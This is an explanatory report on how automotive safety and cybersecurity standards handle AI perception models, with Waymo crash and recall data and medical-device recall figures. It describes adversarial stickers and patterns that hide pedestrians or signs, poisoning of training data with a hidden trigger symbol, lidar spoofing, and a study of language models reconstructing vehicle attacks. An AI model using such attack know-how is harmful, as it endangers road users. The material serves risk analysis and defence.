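Engineers can count how often parts fail, but past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A new car model has no history of attacks, and a clean record for an old one may only mean that nobody has tried yet. Attackers also look for another route when the manufacturer closes one. Chips fail one at a time, but an attack that works on one car may work on every car of that type on the same day. Engineers can more easily judge how much effort an attack takes, because they can examine the product and try the attack themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for a similar rating, called exploitability, for medical devices.

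The calculation for attacks differs from the one for random faults. Suppose ten equally likely faults could each stop a car from braking. Removing nine of them makes the failure about ten times rarer. If ten equally easy attacks could do the same, closing nine of them leaves the feasibility rating unchanged, because the attacker can use the tenth. Likewise, two sensors that each fail independently in one hour out of 10,000 fail together in one out of 100 million, but this multiplication doesn't apply to an attacker who disables both deliberately. In EVITA, an earlier European method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, an attack made of several necessary steps is as feasible as its hardest step.

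This approach lacks three things that a hazard analysis has, the first of which is exposure. Leaving out exposure matters little for the remote intrusion, since the attacker can wait until a pedestrian is in front of the car. But a poster stays in place and works only when a vulnerable car and a pedestrian happen to be there at the same time. That may happen every few minutes at a busy crossing and perhaps once a month on a country lane, but the feasibility rating is the same for both.

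The basic threat analysis also leaves out controllability, and this omission is harder to justify. An attentive driver may brake in time whether the model fails because of fog or because of a poster. A hazard analysis therefore assigns ASIL D to the driverless car and ASIL C to the car with an attentive driver, but the basic threat analysis gives the poster a risk value of 5 for both cars.

Third, engineers lose a rate they could compare with a safety target. ASIL D limits the rate of random hardware failures, but nobody can say how many attacks per billion hours a "very low" rating means. A manufacturer trying to show that its driverless car kills fewer people than human drivers do can add up the estimated deaths from faults and performance insufficiencies, but it has no comparable figure for attacks.

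### Adding the driver and the whole vehicle

EVITA already rated controllability for attacks that could injure people, from C1, where an average person can avoid the accident, to C4, where nobody can. Its severity scale reserves the top level for deaths in several vehicles, which distinguishes an attack on one car from an attack on a fleet. The safety scale in ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

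*TARA+*, a 2019 model, extends the impact rating to include the driver's ability to control the car. It is meant for Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues note in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) that TARA+ does not suit Levels 4 and 5, at which the car must operate without a driver.

Benyahya and colleagues propose instead adding the automation level to the feasibility total as a sixth factor, scored from 0 to 3 like the other five. This factor reflects whether a driver or a remote operator can step in. The result then depends on the human again, but the total mixes feasibility with impact. A remote operator who can stop the car may prevent a death, but does not make a poster any harder to print. Controllability fits better with impact, where *TARA+* places it.

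Researchers found that six of the seven steps in the standard procedure depend on expert opinion, so they ask the experts to score their own certainty and impartiality, among other things. In a trial on the driving computer of a Level 4 vehicle, a software tool listed 550 threats, which the researchers reduced to 40 threat scenarios by removing duplicates and threats that existing controls covered.

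Song and colleagues adapt threat analysis to vehicle approval, for which UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment of the vehicle type. Suppliers usually analyse their own parts, but the manufacturer is responsible for the whole car. In this method, the manufacturer re-rates each supplier's impact ratings to account for the type of vehicle, the number of backup systems and the laws of the country where it will be sold. In a trial on a virtual electric car, false data could make the unit that drives the rear wheels accelerate without warning. The supplier rated the impact severe, but the manufacturer lowered it to major because the central computer can detect and limit abnormal acceleration.

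That reduction is sound only if the attacker has not also taken over the central computer. Song and colleagues describe the weights in their formula as adjustable settings that are not statistically calibrated. They also mention a model by Park and Park that adds exposure and recovery to the rating. Exposure means how accessible the vehicle is and how well known its vulnerabilities are, not how often the vehicle is in a given driving situation. Recovery means how quickly the system can return to normal after an attack.

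### Ratings age

The feasibility of an attack depends on what attackers know, which can change quickly. Breier and Hou give the example of using an electromagnetic pulse to make a car's computer accept unauthorised software. The first attacker needs months to find the right position and timing. The attack scores 17 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, and the total of 27 means very low feasibility. Once someone has published the procedure, another attacker with the same skill and equipment needs about a week. The time score drops to 1 and the total to 11, which means high feasibility, although the car is unchanged.

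The rating of the remote intrusion in the earlier example could change in the same way. If someone publishes the method and the necessary software, a proficient attacker may need only a week and no restricted documents. The total would then fall from 30 to 8, the same as for the poster, and the risk value would rise from 2 to 5. Since cars can stay on the road for well over a decade, Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks for the follower from the start, unless evidence shows that each attacker must repeat the difficult part of the attack.

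Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, found that the standard does not explain how to update a threat analysis. They drew on their own projects and on discussions with practitioners from at least seven automotive companies. They propose that when someone discovers a new weakness, engineers check whether a known attack path includes it. If so, the engineers revise that path's feasibility and risk. If not, they have overlooked a threat and must add it. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, warns that a threat model may be out of date by the time engineers finish updating it.

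### What AI tools change

AI tools now reduce the time and skill that some attacks need. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in its annual report that AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale", according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Later that month, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks using autonomous tools originally made for security testing. These tools can find weaknesses within minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

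The attacks in these reports were on organisations' computer systems, not cars, and mostly exploited simple weaknesses such as guessable passwords. The reports are therefore more useful for assessing threats to a manufacturer's internet servers, which may give attackers a first step towards its cars, than threats to the gateway or the driving computer.

*GARAGE* (2026) tested language models on vehicles more directly. Eight models tried to reconstruct four real attacks on cars, in 320 runs, after the researchers had removed all direct information about each attack. The commercial models reconstructed valid attack paths with an average score of 59 out of 100, but covered only 15 per cent of the stage at which the attacker runs code on the target. Google has since released a successor to Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the models tested, so current models may do better. *GARAGE* concludes that human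 experts are still needed to check whether an attack works.

Engineers re-rating an attack path to account for AI tools would mainly revise the time and expertise factors. Suppose an AI agent shortens the remote intrusion from four months to three weeks. The time factor falls from 17 to 4 and the total from 30 to 17, which is a medium rating. The risk value rises from 2 to 4. If the agent also lets a proficient attacker do an expert's work, the total falls to 14, which is still medium. If it can also work out the restricted information from a second-hand part, the total falls to 11 and the rating becomes high. The equipment factor would stay the same because the attacker would still need a radio transmitter.

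Such changes affect the score unevenly. Shortening the work from five months to two makes no difference, because both score 17. Shortening it from five weeks to four removes 13 points, enough to move an attack path from 25 (very low feasibility) to 12 (high). Engineers therefore need a realistic estimate of how long the attack takes with current tools, particularly when it is close to a month. They must also decide how to rate a beginner who uses a capable agent. Because the scale measures the skill the attacker needs, it is sensible to rate the person as a layman and to treat the agent as standard equipment if anyone can download it.

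The engineers would then have to compare all paths to each threat scenario again, because a different path may now be the easiest. They would also have to revisit every risk they had retained on the assumption that an attack takes months. This is a lot of work in a car with parts from many suppliers. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a tool that scores attack methods on the five factors and combines the scores along a path. Such a tool can repeat the calculation quickly, but the new scores still depend on the accuracy of the time and skill estimates.

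## Why an AI model's weaknesses fit neither analysis well

Separate analyses for accidents and attacks work for most conventional parts because accidents and attacks usually involve different weaknesses. For example, engineers can fix a corroded connector and a guessable password independently. In a trained model, however, the same weakness can cause an accident or let an attack succeed.

### One weakness with two names

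Many camera models change their output when the image changes only slightly. Suppose raindrops on the lens blur a pedestrian's outline and the model misses the person. Engineers would call this a performance insufficiency, which falls under ISO 21448. The introduction to that standard (ISO, 2022) lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of danger in a system without faults, and adds that such causes are relevant to machine learning. Now suppose the lens is clean, but somebody has pasted a printed pattern on the hoarding behind the pedestrian, and the model misses the person again. The model's weights are the same, but its sensitivity is now a vulnerability as defined in ISO/SAE 21434, because an attacker can exploit it.

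Raindrops and attackers change the image in different ways. Most camera systems use neural networks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) suggests that these networks' sensitivity to attack may come partly from their structure, not only from poor training. A much simpler model shows how this could happen. It multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the total for one image is 100 above the threshold.

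Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by one brightness step mostly cancels out. It typically changes the total by about 10 (0.01 times the square root of a million), so the model still reports the pedestrian. An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel in the direction that lowers the total. Changing 10,000 pixels (1% of them) by one step then removes the whole margin of 100. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave much like a simple sum when the changes are small.

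### Average loss and worst-case loss

Engineers can measure a model's errors in two ways. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is an input such as an image, and y is the correct answer. The loss L measures how bad an error is. In the simplest version, L is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one.

Expected loss = E[L(f(x), y)]

E is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often the car encounters each one on the road, so fog counts in proportion to how common it is. This weighting suits the analysis of accidents. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the error rate.

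Worst-case loss = E[max over d of L(f(x + d), y)]

Here, d is a change an attacker could make to the input, such as putting a pattern on a hoarding. For each input, engineers take the change that causes the greatest loss, then average these losses. This worst-case loss can't be lower than the expected loss if the attacker can also leave the input unchanged.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a billboard can show any of 10 million patterns, and the model's only error is to miss every pedestrian in front of the billboard when it shows one particular pattern. If advertisers choose patterns at random, the expected loss is one in 10 million. The worst-case loss is 1, because an attacker can choose that pattern.

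The result depends on which changes engineers allow for d. A model that withstands a change of one brightness step in every pixel may still fail when a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. The worst-case formula also averages over inputs, although an attacker can choose the place and time. If a model is secure at 99 crossings out of 100 and always fails at the other one, its worst-case loss is only 0.01, but an attacker will choose the crossing where it fails. Training that lowers one of the two losses sometimes raises the other, so developers cannot simply reduce both together.

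### What a failure-free test proves

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector in 300,000 independent encounters and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300,000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 100,000 and lower when p is higher. The engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 100,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The same rule gives the three million kilometres of driving in the earlier ISO 21448 example.

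The trials must be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 300,000 images in less than three hours, but these count as far fewer trials because neighbouring images show nearly the same scene.

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is also not very low for a car. If a driverless car meets ten pedestrians an hour in its path, it could fail to detect one every 10,000 hours. The ASIL D limit, one failure per 100 million hours, is 10,000 times stricter. The comparison is rough, because that limit applies to random hardware failures and the car won't hit every pedestrian it fails to detect, but it suggests why engineers rarely rely on a single camera model.

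The test result holds only if the car later meets cases in the same proportions as in the test, and an attacker can change those proportions. In the hoarding example, a test with 300,000 randomly chosen patterns would include the harmful one only about 3 per cent of the time. An attacker with a copy of the model who tries 1,000 patterns a second will find it in less than three hours, or much faster by using the weights to guide the search. Once the pattern is on the hoarding, the car fails at that crossing every time, even though the engineers ran the test and did the arithmetic correctly.

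The test is informative about an attacker who cannot search for patterns that fool the model. A vandal who knows nothing about the model and puts up patterns at random will succeed about as rarely as the advertisers do by accident.

Security testers can also search for harmful patterns themselves. Finding one proves that the model is vulnerable, but if they find none, a better method may still succeed later. The rule of three can't put a limit on that risk, however many searches have failed.

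### Two standards written for AI

A table in ISO 21448 assigns the causes of hazardous events to different standards: electronic faults to ISO 26262, the shortcomings of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448 itself, and attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. This division works if each cause clearly belongs to one row.

The first is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It adapts the rules of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It also covers some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. It leaves hazard analysis to the other vehicle standards. Engineers start from safety requirements for the whole vehicle, derive requirements for the AI component and its data, and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO explains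 that detailed requirements are not possible because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes quickly.

The official scope of ISO/PAS 8800 covers danger from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but does not list attacks. The table of five related publications in its introduction also omits ISO/SAE 21434, though that table covers only publications on AI safety. ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

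The second is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which is for all industries. In a draft, ISO/IEC (2023) defined the equipment it concerns broadly enough to include medical equipment. Engineers classify an AI component by its role in the product and by how well existing safety standards can be applied to its technology. In the simplest class, existing standards are sufficient. The report has a section on adversarial and other malicious inputs and another on protecting a model's data and parameters. As a technical report, it describes risks and methods instead of setting requirements.

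ISO and IEC are replacing it with a series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose first part will contain requirements. Voting on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026. BSI describes the series as including "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". This brings the two subjects into one document, but a company would not be able to work out from general considerations which team should analyse a particular attack.

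### Three cases between the files

Suppose someone puts a few stickers on the road, and a lane-keeping model treats them as a lane marking and steers the car towards oncoming traffic. The car has no fault, and nobody has broken into its network. If the marks were old paint from roadworks, ISO 21448 would clearly apply. But that standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so the safety team can argue that malicious stickers are the security team's responsibility.

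The security team can disagree about whether this is a threat. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a threat scenario needs an asset that loses a security property. The camera recorded the road accurately, and nobody altered an image or a message inside the car. Engineers who take integrity to mean that nobody has tampered with the data will find no threat, while those who take it to mean that the data are correct will find a serious one. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness broadly enough to support the second reading, but it also describes the analysis as a study of harm from compromised vehicle electronics, which supports the first.

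An attacker can poison training data long before the car exists. For example, someone could upload altered photographs to a public collection that a supplier uses to train a pedestrian detector. The finished model works normally, except that it misses anyone carrying a bag with a particular symbol. The two formulas above are for a given model f, but this attacker has changed f itself. Passing a test gives no protection against this attack unless the test images include the symbol.

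ISO/SAE 21434 covers the development of vehicle components, so the trained model is within its scope. The standard allows engineers to consider systems outside the vehicle but does not place them in scope, and nobody in the supply chain controls the public image collection. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on training data that includes a safety analysis of the dataset. That analysis should detect ordinary mistakes, such as labellers regularly overlooking people with umbrellas. An attacker will try to make the altered images look normal, so checks designed for honest mistakes may miss them, and engineers need both documents for this case.

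In the third case, the model makes no error. People have deliberately stood in front of driverless cars to stop them. The model detects a person and the car stops, as it should, but it may then block an ambulance or leave its passengers trapped with someone who is threatening them. Some places are also hazardous to stop in, and the University of York gives the middle of a junction as an example.

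ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road users, and people standing in front of a driverless car are easy to foresee. However, it excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. An earlier version (ISO, 2019) described feature abuse as an intentional alteration of how the system operates. An obvious example would be a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. A pedestrian who blocks a car alters nothing, so this case probably belongs in ISO 21448, but the current wording leaves room for doubt. ISO began work on a draft of the next edition in July 2026, with the same exclusions.

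ISO/SAE 21434 fits this case poorly because every electronic part keeps its security properties. The usual remedies, such as training a model to ignore a sticker, don't help either, because a car must not ignore people who stand in its way.

These boundaries matter less for an insulin pump, because ISO 14971 covers accidental and deliberate causes in one risk management process. The manufacturer still needs both measures of loss, because a glucose model may be accurate on average and still give a dangerous forecast when an attacker has chosen its input readings.

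### Running both procedures on the same model

Pavlitska and colleagues applied HARA and TARA to a camera-based perception system in a highly automated car. They defined the system once for both procedures, carried out the later steps in parallel, and compared the results. They examined five known limitations of neural networks and identified five hazards and nine threat scenarios. The table shows one threat scenario for each limitation.

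| Limitation | Hazard | Threat scenario | Risk level of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The model misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | An unseen object makes the model fail | High |
| Poor efficiency | Late output delays braking or steering | Fast-changing scenes slow the model down | Medium |
| Poor explainability | Engineers cannot find the model's failure modes | An attacker causes errors that are hard to trace | Medium |
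| Poor plausibility | Impossible outputs trigger wrong manoeuvres | An attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
| Poor robustness | Crafted adversarial inputs cause unsafe behaviour | A sticker on a vehicle makes the model report an empty road | High |

Pavlitska and colleagues list adversarial inputs among the hazards, although these inputs are deliberate attacks. They therefore had to give the attacks an exposure rating, which cannot show how often someone will attack or when.

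The opposite happens in the threat analysis. By Pavlitska and colleagues' definition, a threat scenario describes an attacker and a means of attack, but their entry "Unseen object causes model failure" includes no attacker. They rated its feasibility as medium because the input is rare. Rarity is a reason to lower a probability, but it does not make an attack harder. An earlier table in the same paper does include an attacker, who deliberately puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car.

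The rating changes when the analysis specifies the attacker. Someone who drags an odd piece of furniture onto a road needs no skill, special equipment or secret knowledge. With an easy window of opportunity, this attack scores 1 on the points scale in ISO/SAE 21434, which makes its feasibility high instead of medium. For a severe impact, the risk value rises from 4 to 5. This assumes that the attacker can guess which object the model will miss. The attack would score more points if the attacker first had to test many objects on a copy of the model.

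Late output from the model is another threat without an attacker. Pavlitska and colleagues rated it as low risk and proposed accepting it with monitoring. They rated its feasibility as low because it is an "internal issue". But their earlier table lists an attacker who deliberately delays the output. Such an attacker could wait until a pedestrian steps out, so the low rating may suit only accidental delays.

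The entry for explainability shows a different problem. A model that engineers cannot understand does not by itself put anyone in danger on the road, but it is harder to check. This makes the other ratings less certain, and neither procedure has a column for that uncertainty.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without accident data or a panel of experts. Their finding that poor generalisation and poor robustness carry the highest security risks is therefore tentative. The paper is more useful for showing how easily a weakness ends up in the wrong table, even when the same people fill in both tables. If a company has separate teams for the two analyses, each team might also assume that the other had dealt with the weakness.

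### Are the existing standards enough?

Some engineers would reply that the standards already cover these cases if the safety and cybersecurity teams talk to each other. ISO 26262 requires companies to consider effective communication with related disciplines, including cybersecurity, as part of their safety culture (Ward, 2019, *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, mailing-list message). An annex to the standard describes when the two teams can exchange information, from early planning until after production has started. The cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, takes its safety impact scale from ISO 26262.

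*Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) shows in detail how such an exchange can work. Each hazard from the safety analysis becomes a damage scenario in the threat analysis. The safety engineers also describe how the hazard could arise, and the functions and messages they mention become assets. The type of failure indicates which security property to protect. For pedestrian braking, the safety team might write that the car does not brake because the list of detected people is wrong. The security team would then treat the list as an asset and its integrity as the property at risk, and look for ways an attacker could make it wrong.

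This would probably be enough for the stickers, because the security team starts from the dangerous outcome and has no reason to consider only break-ins. It could also uncover poisoned data if the search extends to the sources of the training images. It would not help with people who block a car if the safety team lists only malfunctions, because stopping for a person is not a malfunction. The safety team would first have to list "the car stands still in a dangerous place" as a hazard.

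The reply also depends on companies making good use of these connections. The ISO 26262 annex is informative, so companies need not follow it, and ISO/SAE say only that coordination with other disciplines can support the analysis. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports that the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers only the interface with cybersecurity, and cites an analysis that found ISO/SAE 21434 too abstract. In a white paper, BSI notes that practical guidance for everyday cooperation between the two disciplines is still limited.

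Better communication would help most if the teams also shared what they learn about the model. If tests in fog show that a detector relies heavily on the outline of a person's legs, the security team knows which part of the image an attacker would try to disguise. If security testers find that a striped pattern hides a pedestrian from the detector, the safety team can check whether striped awnings or fences do the same.

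## What accidents and attacks have shown so far

Crash rates come from ordinary use and are close to an expected loss. Evidence about attacks comes mostly from experiments in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail, so it is closer to a worst-case loss. A wrong output hurts someone only if the rest of the system acts on it, and many experiments don't test whether it does.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

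The most detailed figures are for Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Companies in the United States must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses these reports to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. All three authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

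The comparison is difficult because companies have to report much smaller incidents than people do. Until the rules changed in 2025, a company had to file a federal report even if its robotaxi only scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They kept 736 after removing those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on the car.

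Researchers read the company's account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe in 22 per cent of cases. Sixty-four of these crashes involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, it was 4 per cent higher.

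The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but only a large error would remove the difference. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 reportable crashes instead of 64. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 455 driverless Waymo incidents in the same federal data. For the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have had to miss about 140 reportable crashes among the other 390 or so incidents.

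They may have overlooked some. The operators write the accounts, and Jang found that these often omit facts. The reporting form named a police force in 512 incidents. A language model that read only the written accounts judged that 240 of those incidents would not have led to a police report, and 237 of those 240 accounts never mentioned the police.

Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so the study could include companies that do not publish their mileage. In rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars in the reported crashes were empty. Because an empty car has no passenger to injure, this accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference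 in how often crashes cause injuries.

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It shows 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, close to the 81 per cent that IIHS found for the earlier years, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo had only about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

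Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to settle how they compare with human drivers on deaths. At the national rate of a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

The figures also cover only one company. Other operators do not publish enough mileage for anyone to work out their crash rates, and a driverless system can perform far worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

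The IIHS and Waymo results do not cover freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the years IIHS studied and Waymo compares crash rates only on ordinary streets.

### Dangerous behaviour without an attacker

Recalls reveal more than crash rates do about why a car did something dangerous, because the manufacturer has to describe the defect to NHTSA. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update.

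According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. In six cases in Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the other seven, near San Francisco, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, given priority to avoiding another hazard, or both.

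Waymo had updated all 3,871 affected cars by the end of June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes another 11 times without a collision, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies). *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways. The company then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued a new recall. That recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

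In other cases, the car recognised the situation and still did the wrong thing. American drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on. When NHTSA opened an investigation, it described a car that stopped, drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off, and continued past its extended stop sign.

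Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions from its cars running school bus stop signs over about seven weeks. The cars were driving about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per million miles. A test of ordinary length would probably miss a fault that rare. The update may not have fixed the fault. In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

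Two other recalls are similar. On faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty car encountered a flooded lane in April on a road with a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle, according to AutoSpies. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

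In the bus, flood and police cases, the car detected what it needed to, but the planning software then made a bad decision or did not keep track of something that had gone out of view. Tests of the perception model alone might have found nothing wrong. Engineers who treat that model as the only AI risk would miss such failures.

A car can also injure someone without any obvious error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a nine-year-old who ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles in Santa Monica. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Even if it brakes hard without delay, a car at that speed needs about four metres to stop. The board has not yet determined the cause.

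Earlier accidents were worse. Teoh and colleagues report that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown them into its path. Both companies' driverless programmes later closed.

### Recalls and adverse events in medicine

Nobody can calculate a similar accident rate for medical AI because nobody counts how often doctors and patients use each device. Researchers count recalls and reports of harm instead.

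*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 43, or 4.8 per cent, of the 903 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by August 2024. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The proportion eventually recalled will be higher, because many of the devices had been on the market only a short time.

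The researchers also looked at problem reports from the United States and safety notices from 18 European countries. People had not used 12 of the recalled devices as the manufacturer expected, which was the most common problem. Eleven had software problems and ten gave wrong or unexpected results, and one device could have several problems. The figures do not show how often the trained model was at fault. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with equipment but only 2.1 per cent of software-only products, though some recalls of combined products probably had nothing to do with AI.

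Manufacturers recalled 2.6 per cent of devices with a published clinical study and 7.8 per cent of those without one, but this difference was much less certain once the researchers allowed for the type of device and other characteristics. After that adjustment, devices with missing study information had an estimated 39 per cent higher risk of recall, with a plausible range from 16 per cent lower to about 250 per cent higher.

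The researchers found no problem report or safety notice for 826 of the 903 devices. These devices may have caused no problems, or people may not have linked the problems to the devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether the FDA's reporting database, which was not designed for AI, captures problems specific to AI devices. For example, no single missed tumour would reveal that a model is slightly worse at finding tumours in younger patients.

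*From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. About 43 of the reports (16 per cent) described actual harm, and 4 per cent described near misses. These percentages cannot show how risky the devices are, because people are more likely to report an event that hurt someone.

Most of the devices that Ren and colleagues studied are for radiology, where a doctor usually reviews the model's output before it affects the patient. A model that misses a tumour does harm if the doctor relies on it and misses the tumour too. Recall data do not show how often doctors notice such errors, so they are of little use for estimating how often a wrong output leads to wrong treatment.

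### Altered traffic signs

Researchers have shown for years that a printed sticker can make an AI model miss a traffic sign, but mostly on models they had downloaded or trained themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four cars from 2023 and 2024. They developed the stickers on two publicly available AI models, because car makers keep their own secret, and put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognised both signs, so they tested 30 combinations of attack, AI model, sign and car.

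Researchers drove towards each sign at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, three times per combination. Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs every time. With stickers, the attack worked in 2 of the 30 combinations, or 6.67 per cent. Both involved the stop sign and the same car, and the attack worked in all three runs of each. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when they moved an attack from one model to another.

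Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it had disappeared, until they had driven past its position. A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If the car has 20 independent chances to detect a stop sign, and the sticker defeats each one with a probability of 90 per cent, the probability that it defeats all 20 is only about 12 per cent (0.9^20). Memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because one mistaken detection is enough. A poster with only a 5 per cent probability of causing a false detection at each of 20 independent chances has a 64 per cent probability of succeeding at least once.

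In real driving the chances are not independent, because neighbouring images are similar. Memory also does not explain the pattern in these tests, since the car that the stickers fooled had this kind of memory and the only car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' models and the public ones are probably more important.

The low average is only partly reassuring. Three failed runs are too few to rule out an attack that works more than half the time. An attacker who owns the same type of car can also try several stickers and keep one that works. On the vulnerable car, two of the six stickers for stop signs worked.

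The earlier threat analysis of a printed pattern gave no points for secret knowledge because it assumed that a pattern made for a public model would also fool the car. These tests suggest that this assumption holds for some cars but not most, so engineers should test it on their own product before rating the attack.

The researchers counted an attack as successful when the dashboard failed to show the stop sign. No car drove through a junction as a result. The dashboard symbol is a reminder, and a driver who is looking at the road can still see the sign. Hiding the sign from the car would be more dangerous if the car stopped by itself and its driver had come to rely on this.

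The memory that protects a car from stickers would also have helped the Waymo car that stopped detecting the police officer. It is one of the few measures that could help against both accidents and attacks. However, a car that stores a false sign in memory will keep acting on it.

### False laser echoes

Many driverless cars carry lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures distances from the echoes. An attacker can send false pulses to make the sensor detect an object that does not exist, or interfere with the echoes so that it misses a real object.

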